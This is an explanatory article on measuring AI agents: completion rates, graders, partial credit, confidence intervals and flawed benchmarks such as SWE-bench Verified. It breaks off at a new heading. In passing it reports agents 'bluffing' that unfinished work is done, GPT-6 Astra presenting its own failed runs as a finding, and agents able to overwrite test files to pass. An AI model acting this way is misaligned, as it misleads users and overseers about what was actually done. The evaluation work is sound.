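# Task metrics for AI agents: completion rate, time to completion, retries and human intervention

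## How measuring an agent differs from measuring a conversation

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Definitions vary, but the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of 30 agents, observes that most stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to do long, complex tasks. The tools may be a web browser, a command line or an airline's booking system, and the agent keeps using them until it stops or something stops it. Companies use agents to fix software faults, process refunds, research markets and fill in forms. Anyone who builds or buys an agent wants to know how often it finishes the job, how long it takes, how many attempts it needs and how often a person has to step in.

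*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop of actions. The paper's figures suggest that the harness affects scores considerably. They come from public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for 20 models that had each run under at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, scored 64.7% under one harness and 78.4% under another. Leaderboard entries also differ in prompts and budgets, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. Still, a score reported with only the model's name is hard to interpret.

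A task is one piece of work with a starting state, an instruction and a condition for success. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it lasts from the instruction until the agent stops or is stopped. The run log is the time-stamped record of everything the agent and any person did during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and its log a "transcript", which other authors call a "trajectory". The grader is the program, person or other AI model that decides whether a run succeeded. Because a model's outputs vary, the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators usually do several runs of each task.

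### How people judge conversations

A chatbot takes less setup to evaluate than an agent, because its only output is the reply. An evaluator can rate each reply, or compare two and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studies both methods. Its MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. On its Chatbot Arena website, visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

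Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers also tried language models as judges. GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Ratings of single answers can drift when the judge model changes, and they may miss small differences between answers. Comparing answers in pairs avoids some of these problems, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

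Presentation also affected the judges' verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in only 65% of cases. In another test, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but any judge that sees only the reply still has nothing else on which to base its verdict.

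### What changes when the system acts

An agent's success depends on the state of the world, so a measure that looks only at what the agent says is seriously limited. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, applies the same rule to a clinic pickup that is about to lapse. The agent succeeds if it obtains confirmation that the pickup is safe, and an inquiry that the clinic has only accepted does not count. The benchmark scores delivery of the agent's action separately from the resulting outcome, since an action can be delivered without achieving the outcome.

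Agents sometimes claim to have done more than they did. Arena, the platform that grew out of Chatbot Arena, now lets people give whole jobs to agents. In the logs, its staff found cases where an agent presented work as finished when it could have pointed out that part was incomplete. They call this "bluffing" and describe it as rarer than leaving part of the work undone, but more consequential. A rater who read only the closing message would have no reason to give the agent a lower rating.

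Errors also build up over a run. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are never corrected. A run of 16 steps, close to the average number of tool calls per session that Arena counted in one week of 2026, would then be error-free 85% of the time, and a run of 100 steps 37% of the time. A judge who rated each step separately would give both runs the same high average. This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and fix their mistakes, and too optimistic where one mistake makes the next more likely. Some mistakes also can't be fixed. Xu (2026) points out in *AI Agent Systems* that an early misclick on a website can leave the agent in a state it can't recover from, and that repeated attempts can trigger rate limits or lock the account.

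Cost also matters when measuring an agent. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gives median costs per task in autumn 2026 that range from $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna at low effort to $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The more expensive agent also performed far better, so the extra cost wasn't necessarily wasted. List prices are a poor guide to what a task will cost. Arena found that some models with lower prices cost more in use, because they took more steps or because users needed more turns to get what they wanted. An agent's actions can also lose money, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, whereas a user can ignore a bad reply. Xu separates low-risk queries that only read information from operations such as payments and software deployments, which the agent may be unable to undo.

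Agents can reach the same result by many routes, so it is risky to score them against a model answer. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen. They advise grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. In one of their cases, the model Opus 4.5 was working on a booking problem and found a loophole in an airline's policy. It got the customer a better solution than the designers had planned for, but failed the test as written. The customer would call that a success, but an airline that had to honour the loophole might not, so the case is less clear than the engineers make it sound.

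Finally, a person may step in while an agent is working. In a chat the human speaks at every turn, so there is no need to record their participation separately. With an agent, the person hands over a job, may leave, and may return to correct, approve or take over the work. When they do, the result is partly their work. In Arena's logs, most opening messages delegate a whole job, and after the first response users take back control far more often than they hand over more. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varies the degree of human participation and records human steps alongside success, so that readers can see how much help a given score required.

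Preferences are still useful. In *Computer Agent Arena*, a study of agents that operate a computer, people cast 2,201 votes over 12 agents. Correctness influenced their preferences most. When two agents had completed about as much, people favoured the one that interacted better with the user and corrected itself, which a pass mark would miss. Yet Arena, which is known for pairwise votes, stopped using them for its agent ranking. It assigns models to sessions at random and compares whether the user marks the task as a success, whether the user accepts a correction, and how many further commands the agent needs after one fails. It changed its list of signals in November 2026, so even Arena has evidently not settled on what to record.

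### PARADISE: success minus costs

Scoring a system by what it got done and how much effort that took is much older than language models. In the 1990s, engineers were building telephone systems that answered spoken questions about things like train times. In 1995, the Italian researchers Danieli and Gerbino compared two of these systems. Agent A checked each detail with an explicit question ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while Agent B included its guess in the next question and left the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A completed more transactions, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody had a principled way to decide which was better.

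*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) separates the task from the conversation. It represents a train enquiry as a table of four items: departure city, arrival city, morning or evening, and departure time. After each dialogue, the evaluator compares the values that the caller and the system arrived at with the correct ones. This part of the score does not depend on how they reached them.

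Some tasks are easier to get right by luck, so the authors measured success with the kappa coefficient, which subtracts chance agreement:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. A κ of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means it makes no mistakes. In the paper's illustration, Agent A matches 79.5% of values when 7.9% would match by chance, so κ = 0.716 / 0.921 = 0.777. Agent B matches 59%, which gives a κ of 0.555.

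Costs are anything a designer would want less of, such as elapsed time, the number of utterances, or the number of utterances spent on repairing a misunderstanding. In the sample dialogues Agent A's conversation takes 23 utterances and Agent B's takes 10. These quantities come in different units, so Walker and colleagues convert each to a Z score, written N: subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. They then combine them:

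Performance = α·N(κ) − [w₁·N(c₁) + w₂·N(c₂) + …]

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and α and the w's are weights. Callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression sets the weights by estimating how much success and each cost contribute to their answers.

The paper illustrates the method with invented results for 16 callers, eight per agent. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out, partly because it was closely correlated with repairs (0.91). Agent B succeeded less often than Agent A but had a higher mean performance (0.44 against −0.44) because the score also took repairs into account.

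That reversal is only an illustration, because the data are hypothetical. Even in those data, the difference is only a trend (p < .07). The result depended on the number of repair utterances, and the invented figures for these differ from the real comparison, in which Danieli and Gerbino found fewer with Agent A. The example does show that ranking agents by success can produce a different order from ranking them by overall performance, depending on the weights.

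The source of the weights is also the framework's weak point. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other agents or tasks without further testing, and they acknowledged that their success measure could not reward a system for suggesting an express train over a local one. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues later applied the approach to conversations between librarians and callers and found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Predictions improved when they also counted how often the speakers overlapped in talk unrelated to the task, presumably a sign of rapport. When an agent takes actions, users may also fill out a satisfaction survey at the end of the run before they see the consequences. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) nevertheless still describes the framework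 as a widely used baseline.

### The four measures, read off one run

The measures for today's agents still separate success from the time and attempts it takes, and they count human involvement separately. Completion rate is the share of runs that a grader marks as successful, and it means little unless the evaluator states which runs were counted. Time to completion runs from the instruction to the end of the task. A retry is either a new run at the same task or a repeated action within one run. Human intervention is any human action that affects the run after the first instruction, whether an approval, an answer, a correction, an interruption or a takeover.

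An invented example shows all four in one record. An airline has cancelled a flight, and the traveller tells an agent to rebook it.

| Time (min:sec) | Entry in the run log |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The traveller gives the instruction |
| 0:40 | A call to the flight-search tool fails |
| 0:45 | The agent repeats the call, which succeeds |
| 2:10 | The agent proposes a flight and asks for approval |
| 7:10 | The traveller approves |
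| 8:00 | The agent reports that it has rebooked the flight |

Completion is the only measure that a grader cannot determine from the log. The log's last line is the agent's own report, so the grader has to check the airline's system for a reservation on the approved flight. A single run shows only whether the agent completed the task that time, so measuring a completion rate requires more runs.

The elapsed time is 8 minutes, or 3 minutes excluding the time from 2:10 to 7:10 that the agent spent waiting for the traveller. A traveller standing in a departure hall cares about the full 8 minutes. An engineer comparing two agents would do better with the 3-minute figure, because the waiting time depends on when the traveller looked at their phone.

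There is one repeated call, at 0:45, and no repeated run. The only intervention is the approval at 7:10. The question at 2:10 is a help request, meaning that the agent stopped to ask a person something, and counting it as an intervention too would record the same exchange twice. The intervention count does not measure effort, since the traveller may have approved in five seconds or spent five minutes reading the fare conditions.

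An evaluator can collect most of this from the log automatically. For example, the framework in *UniACE* (2026) extracts steps, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and elapsed time from the logs of every run. Because the logs remain available, researchers can add another measure later without rerunning the agents.

In his survey of the field, Xu concludes that "a single headline success metric is insufficient", because agents differ in how much they plan, check and retry, and those differences carry hidden costs. He gives formulas for the success rate and the mean time to completion, lists retries among the efficiency measures, and measures human intervention in two ways, one averaged over tasks and one divided by the number of steps. His recovery rate is the share of tasks with a tool failure that still succeeded. The flight run would be included because a tool failed at 0:40,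 and it would count as a recovery if the booking turned out to exist.

Agents can have similar success rates but differ in speed and cost. Guo and colleagues list two harnesses that ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench and scored 76.4% and 74.7%. The median run took 6.3 minutes with the first and 9.6 minutes with the second, and 7.9% and 18.2% of runs, respectively, hit the time limit. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding work and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even where success rates were similar.

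## Completion rate: turning runs into a percentage

A completion rate depends on decisions the evaluator makes before dividing successes by runs. Two evaluators with the same run logs can get rates more than ten percentage points apart without either making a mistake.

### What counts as success

The success condition describes the state the agent has to leave behind. For the cancelled flight, "the traveller has a new reservation" would be too loose, since an agent could satisfy it by booking the wrong day or leaving the traveller with two tickets. A stricter condition would require exactly one reservation, on the flight the traveller approved, with nothing else in the account changed. The condition also needs a limit on time or steps, because otherwise no one can tell when a run that is still going has failed.

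Games have the clearest success conditions. In SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent plays the card game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, and a run succeeds if the agent wins. The completion rate still depends on the difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

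Paid work has no such rule, so someone has to decide what counts as complete. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the index's main metric, the "automation rate", as the share of projects where human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent reached 16%, up from 2.5% eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A lower standard, such as work that a client could use after an hour of corrections, would presumably give a higher rate for the same deliverables.

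### Choosing a grader

The cheapest grader to run is usually a program that compares the system's final state, such as the airline's record of the booking, with the expected one. The evaluator needs access to the system, a way to restore the same starting state before every run, and a task with one acceptable result or a short list of them. This method works well for bookings, refunds and account settings.

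Live systems are harder to test on. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten apps that runs on physical Android phones. The researchers chose goals that a viewer can confirm on the screen. When they mapped the apps, they treated payments, order submissions and changes of authorisation as boundaries. This is a sensible precaution, but it means tests on live apps tend to leave out the actions with the most at stake.

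For software, the usual grader is a set of hidden tests. The agent receives a faulty program, and when it stops, the evaluator runs the tests on the repaired code. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything that worked before still works. The evaluator hides the tests so that the agent can't write code that only satisfies them. It is hard to write tests that accept every correct repair. For example, a test that calls a function by a particular name will reject a correct repair that gives the function a different name. Tests also can't establish whether the code is readable to other programmers.

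A program can't check whether a poster looks good or a research plan is sensible, so evaluators have people judge this kind of work. The judges either compare the result with a professional's, as in the Remote Labor Index, or apply a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria written for the task, such as "the chart uses the latest figures" or "the memo names the main legal risk". It makes the judgement easier to repeat and shows where the work fell short, but experts have to spend time writing the criteria and applying them to every run.

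Language models can apply a rubric much faster than people can. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) covers tasks from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care doctor. Each task would take an expert between one and eight hours, 3.5 on average. A panel of language models grades each response against a task-specific rubric, and its grades correlate highly with human ones. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate. If the panel scored every response ten points higher than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but every reported score would be ten points too high.

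To find such errors, evaluators have to compare a model judge's decisions with human ones item by item. For its benchmark APEX-Agents, the data company Mercor (2026) labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 runs by hand, used them to improve the judge's instructions, and kept 354 items aside for checking. The new judge was more accurate than the average member of a panel of three human graders. However, its false-negative rate, the share of items met by the agent that the judge rejected, rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. Mercor accepted this because the judge had become much better at catching one way of gaming the rubric.

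Many evaluators combine graders. In GraceBench, models label every step of a run, and human experts label a 10% sample without seeing the models' labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimate of the labeling error rate, so nobody has to watch all 3,718 runs.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

The strictest way to score a run is pass or fail, where the agent passes only if it meets every part of the success condition. Partial credit scores the run by how much of the task the agent completed. Suppose the agent finds a flight, proposes it and gets approval, but the booking fails. The run fails under pass/fail scoring, but earns 75% under partial credit if the four steps are weighted equally.

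That 75% is useful to an agent's developer because it distinguishes an agent that fails at the last step from one that can't find the search page. On very hard tasks, where every agent's pass rate is near zero, partial credit may be the only way to tell agents apart. For a customer, the value of partly finished work depends on whether a person can take over where the agent stopped. Three-quarters of a market report can save an analyst a morning, but a bank transfer that stops three-quarters of the way through leaves someone with a problem to sort out.

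The vocabulary is unfortunately confusing, because several papers use "success rate" for the share of runs that pass and keep "completion rate" for partial credit. One of them is about a robotic arm that operates a phone by touching its screen. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *See-Control*, had a person carry out each of 155 tasks first and recorded how many steps that took. For each task, they then define

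completion rate = steps the agent completed successfully / steps the person needed

and average the result over all tasks. If the person needed eight steps and the agent got six right before failing, the completion rate for the task is 75%. The formula has no upper limit. An agent that reaches the goal by a longer route, with each step successful, could score above 100% unless the evaluator caps the score or counts only the steps that the person also took.

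In GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues represent each app as a map of screens linked by the actions that lead from one to another. Each task has its own section of the map, including alternative valid routes, and the completion rate is how much of the required section the agent completed. Because the score doesn't depend on a single person's route, it is fairer to an agent that takes an unusual but valid path, but somebody has to map the app first. The ten maps contain 2,909 distinct screens.

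*HAS-Bench* reports a "delivery rate" alongside passes and partial credit. This is the share of runs in which the agent produced any output relevant to the task, even if it was wrong, within the permitted number of steps. The table gives all three figures for the same sets of runs, in which the agent worked with a simulated human partner. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between the three figures are still informative.

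| Model and type of task | Passed in full | Average partial credit | Delivered something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, telecom support | 9.0% | 52.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1, research | 66.7% | 77.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, research | 0.0% | 21.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 1.7% | 13.2% | 35.7% |

A supplier could say the telecom agent completes 9%, 53% or 95% of its work, and each figure would follow a published definition. The delivery rate still helps explain failures. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a research proposal in most runs, but none was good enough, whereas Llama usually produced nothing on the coding tasks.

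Partial credit and pass rate can also move in opposite directions. On 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 passed 16.1% when it worked alone and 9.7% with the simulated partner, while its average partial credit rose from 46.4% to 56.9%. Passes fell only from five tasks to three, which may be due to chance. Still, reporting just one of the two measures could mislead readers about whether the partner helped.

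### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to find out how much of its own work agents could take over. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly in their jobs, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. In the first attempt, by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, the agents failed every task.

The organisation published a larger version in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had one attempt per task, without human help, and got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would receive.

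In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. The score gives partial credit, so 65% means that the output met that share of the rubric items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye write that every one of these tasks "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it".

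An agent that meets two-thirds of the criteria is still likely to finish almost nothing, because finishing requires meeting all of them. If a rubric has ten items and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. Real rubric items are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the agents collected many of their points on the easier ones. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

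In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A rubric might deduct only a few points for this, but a reader who relied on the finding would be badly misled. An evaluator who uses partial credit should therefore consider making some items compulsory and giving no credit to a run that fails them.

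When the test was repeated in November with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. The tests are small and come from a single organisation with demanding standards, so they can't establish how agents would do in offices generally. But they are good evidence that an agent can earn a partial score of two-thirds without completing any task well enough for an employer to accept the work as it stands.

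### Which runs to count

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the agent passes 62. In 20 it finishes but gets the task wrong, and another 10 are cut off when they hit a limit on time, steps or tokens. The machine crashes in 5. In the last 3 the task itself is broken, for example because it requires a flight that does not exist in the test database. An evaluator could report any of three completion rates for these runs.

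| Runs counted | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 62 / 100 | 62.0% |
| All except crashes and broken tasks | 62 / 92 | 67.4% |
| Only runs that the agent finished | 62 / 82 | 75.6% |

The third rate is the hardest to defend. If the limit was part of the task, an agent that hit it did not do the task. Leaving out runs that hit the limit also rewards an agent for getting stuck. If 10 of the 20 wrong answers had instead been endless loops that hit the limit, the agent would have completed no more runs, but its rate would have risen from 75.6% to 86.1% because the denominator would have shrunk from 82 to 72.

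If the agent did not cause a crash, the best remedy is to repeat the run. If that is impossible, the evaluator can calculate the range the completion rate could fall in. Without the 3 broken tasks there are 97 runs, so the rate would be 63.9% if all 5 crashed runs had failed and 69.1% if all had passed. The evaluator needs to check the cause of each crash, because an agent that fills the disk with temporary files and brings down the machine has failed the task.

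Evaluators should remove broken tasks from the total for every agent in the comparison. They tend to look for faults in the tasks that agents failed, and so miss broken tasks that let a wrong answer pass. If they inspect only the failures, each correction can only raise the completion rate. It is safer to inspect a sample of passes too, and to write down the exclusion rules before seeing any results.

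For most purposes 67.4% is the best of the three figures, since it excludes only what the agent could not have affected. A company that wants to know how often its customers will get what they asked for might prefer 62%, because customers experience crashes too. A report that gives all five counts lets readers calculate the rate they need.

It can also be unclear which model a run measures. When Anthropic re-released its model Fable 5, it added a safety classifier that sends blocked requests to a different model, Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-release passed 54.8% of software tasks on the first attempt, roughly 10 points less than the original. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%. A customer buys the combination, so 54.8% is the right figure for a customer. A researcher who wants to study Fable 5 itself might drop the runs in which Opus 4.8 took over,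 but that would change the mix of tasks, because the classifier reacts to coding and debugging requests that resemble security work.

The rate also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the 65% is a plain average over 11 tasks, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise it to about 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but scores from different versions are then not comparable, and an agent's average could stay at two-thirds while it took over more of the work.

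### How uncertain the rate is

A rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and another set of runs would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary. For a proportion p from n independent runs it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.62 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, or from 52% to 72%. If an evaluator repeated the set of 100 runs many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

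The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task share the same instruction, starting state and difficulties. If a task depends on an obscure setting that the agent doesn't know about, the agent will probably fail three runs in a row for the same reason. Those failures reveal a lot about that task but little about how the agent would do on others. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters.

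Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs, or 92.1%, in a test on programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. It passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, a form of pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k runs. If the 63 runs are treated as independent, the 92.1% pass rate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

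To calculate the error by task, the evaluator first works out the pass rate for each task, then takes the average of those rates and their standard deviation, s. With J tasks and the same number of runs for each, the standard error is

SE = s / √J

Sixty-three runs of 21 tasks make three runs per task, assuming an even split. Five runs failed, including all three runs of the task that never passed. If the other two failures came from different tasks, 18 tasks have a pass rate of 1, two have 2/3 and one has 0. The average is still 92.1%, the standard deviation is 0.233, and the standard error is 0.233 / √21 = 0.051, or 5.1 points. (If both failures came from the same task, the standard error is 5.6 points.) The simple formula understated the standard error by about a third. The same method works for partial credit, with each task's average score in place of its pass rate.

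More runs at the same tasks would barely help. Repetition averages out the part of the 5.1 points that comes from luck within each task, but not the part that comes from differences between tasks. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the error only to about 4.6 points. To get much below that, the evaluator has to add tasks. Runs can be expensive. A single run of one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, another Epoch benchmark, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). With a fixed budget, one run each at many tasks generally gives a more precise overall rate than many runs at a few, although it doesn't measure how consistent the agent is.

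All this assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger set that the evaluator cares about. A company that has 21 recurring jobs, and only wants to predict how the agent will do on those, can ignore the differences between tasks. The only source of error is then chance variation between runs of the same task, and on the same assumptions the standard error for the same 63 runs falls from 5.1 points to 2.2.

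Tasks can form clusters too. In GraceBench, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 63.9% of the 169 tasks under one of two instruction styles, with one run per task. The simple formula gives an error of 3.7 points. But the tasks come from only ten apps, and an agent that can't work out an app's menus will probably fail several of that app's tasks. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent would do on other apps should calculate the error by app.

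The interval of 1.96 standard errors is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. For the Rails result, it runs from 82% to an impossible 102%. One alternative is the bootstrap, which *HAS-Bench* uses for its 95% intervals. A computer draws 21 tasks at random from the 21 in the test, with repeats allowed, and calculates their average rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This range can't go above 100%, and it takes the clusters into account because the computer draws each task with all its runs.

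The bootstrap also fails when every result is the same. If an agent passes none of 11 tasks, both methods wrongly give an error of zero. It is better to calculate the probability directly. If the true rate were 24%, the chance of failing all 11 tasks would be 0.76^11, or about 5%. So zero passes out of 11 rules out a high completion rate, but the agent might still complete one task in five.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task, subtracting one agent's pass rate from the other's and then calculating the average and standard error of the differences as before. Tasks that are easy or hard for both agents largely cancel out, so the comparison is usually more precise than the two separate intervals suggest. On the Rails tasks, Fable 5.1 passed 58 runs and its predecessor Fable 5 passed 57. That difference of one run, or 1.6 points, is too small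 under any method of calculation to be good evidence that the newer model completes more.

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in runs and tasks. It does not account for changes in the grader, the rule about cut-off runs or the harness, any of which can matter more. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). More runs would have made both scores more precise but would not have removed the 37-point gap between them.

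## When the completion score is wrong

A confidence interval doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. The grader may mark a failed run as successful (a false pass) or a successful run as failed (a false failure). The completion rate can also mislead even when the grader works as designed. The agent may have cheated or broken a rule to reach the goal, or the evaluator may have assumed success without checking.

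### Tests that a useless agent can pass

In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a traveller may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the grader checks only that the airline's records are unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, considered an agent that returns an empty response to every request. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so this agent scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

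The records were correct after each of these passes, but the agent had not looked up any rules, and a real traveller would have received no answer. A better success condition would also require the agent to tell the traveller that the airline doesn't allow the change.

Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist for benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means that the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. The table gives examples.

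| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
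| OSWorld (operating a computer), browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by replacing the tests, but this does not show that any published score was obtained that way. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from re-examining code that other researchers had already reported on. The OSWorld case shows that a grader can become less accurate over time. An agent that did nothing wrong would score lower each time a website changed its layout.

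### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the faulty code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests grade its fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and filtered out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Developers then routinely quoted their scores on it when they announced new models.

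METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, checked whether the software's maintainers would accept the repairs that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, 265 of which had passed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements.

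To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs merged would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

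Whether the rejected repairs are false passes depends on the success condition. Some did not fix the fault or broke other code, which is failure under almost any definition. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those are false passes if the agent's job is to produce code the project will accept, but not if its job is only to remove the fault. METR adds that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may differ for current agents.

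The benchmark also has false failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features not mentioned in the description. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so many correct repairs fail.

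OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed tasks that should have been close to impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. OpenAI attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some tasks from memory. A remembered repair still works, so it is not a false pass.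 But it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a fault it had never seen, which is what readers of the score want to know.

METR's findings are compatible with OpenAI's, although they seem to conflict. METR assumed that repairs that fail the tests are bad, and checked this on 31 failing repairs for 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid repairs for only one of the tasks. The findings can differ because unfair tests should be more common among the tasks that a strong model keeps failing, and because an unfair test can still reject a repair that is wrong for some other reason. METR's sample is also small, and one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

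Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be false, since for 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault that reviewing engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little.

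### Language models as judges of runs

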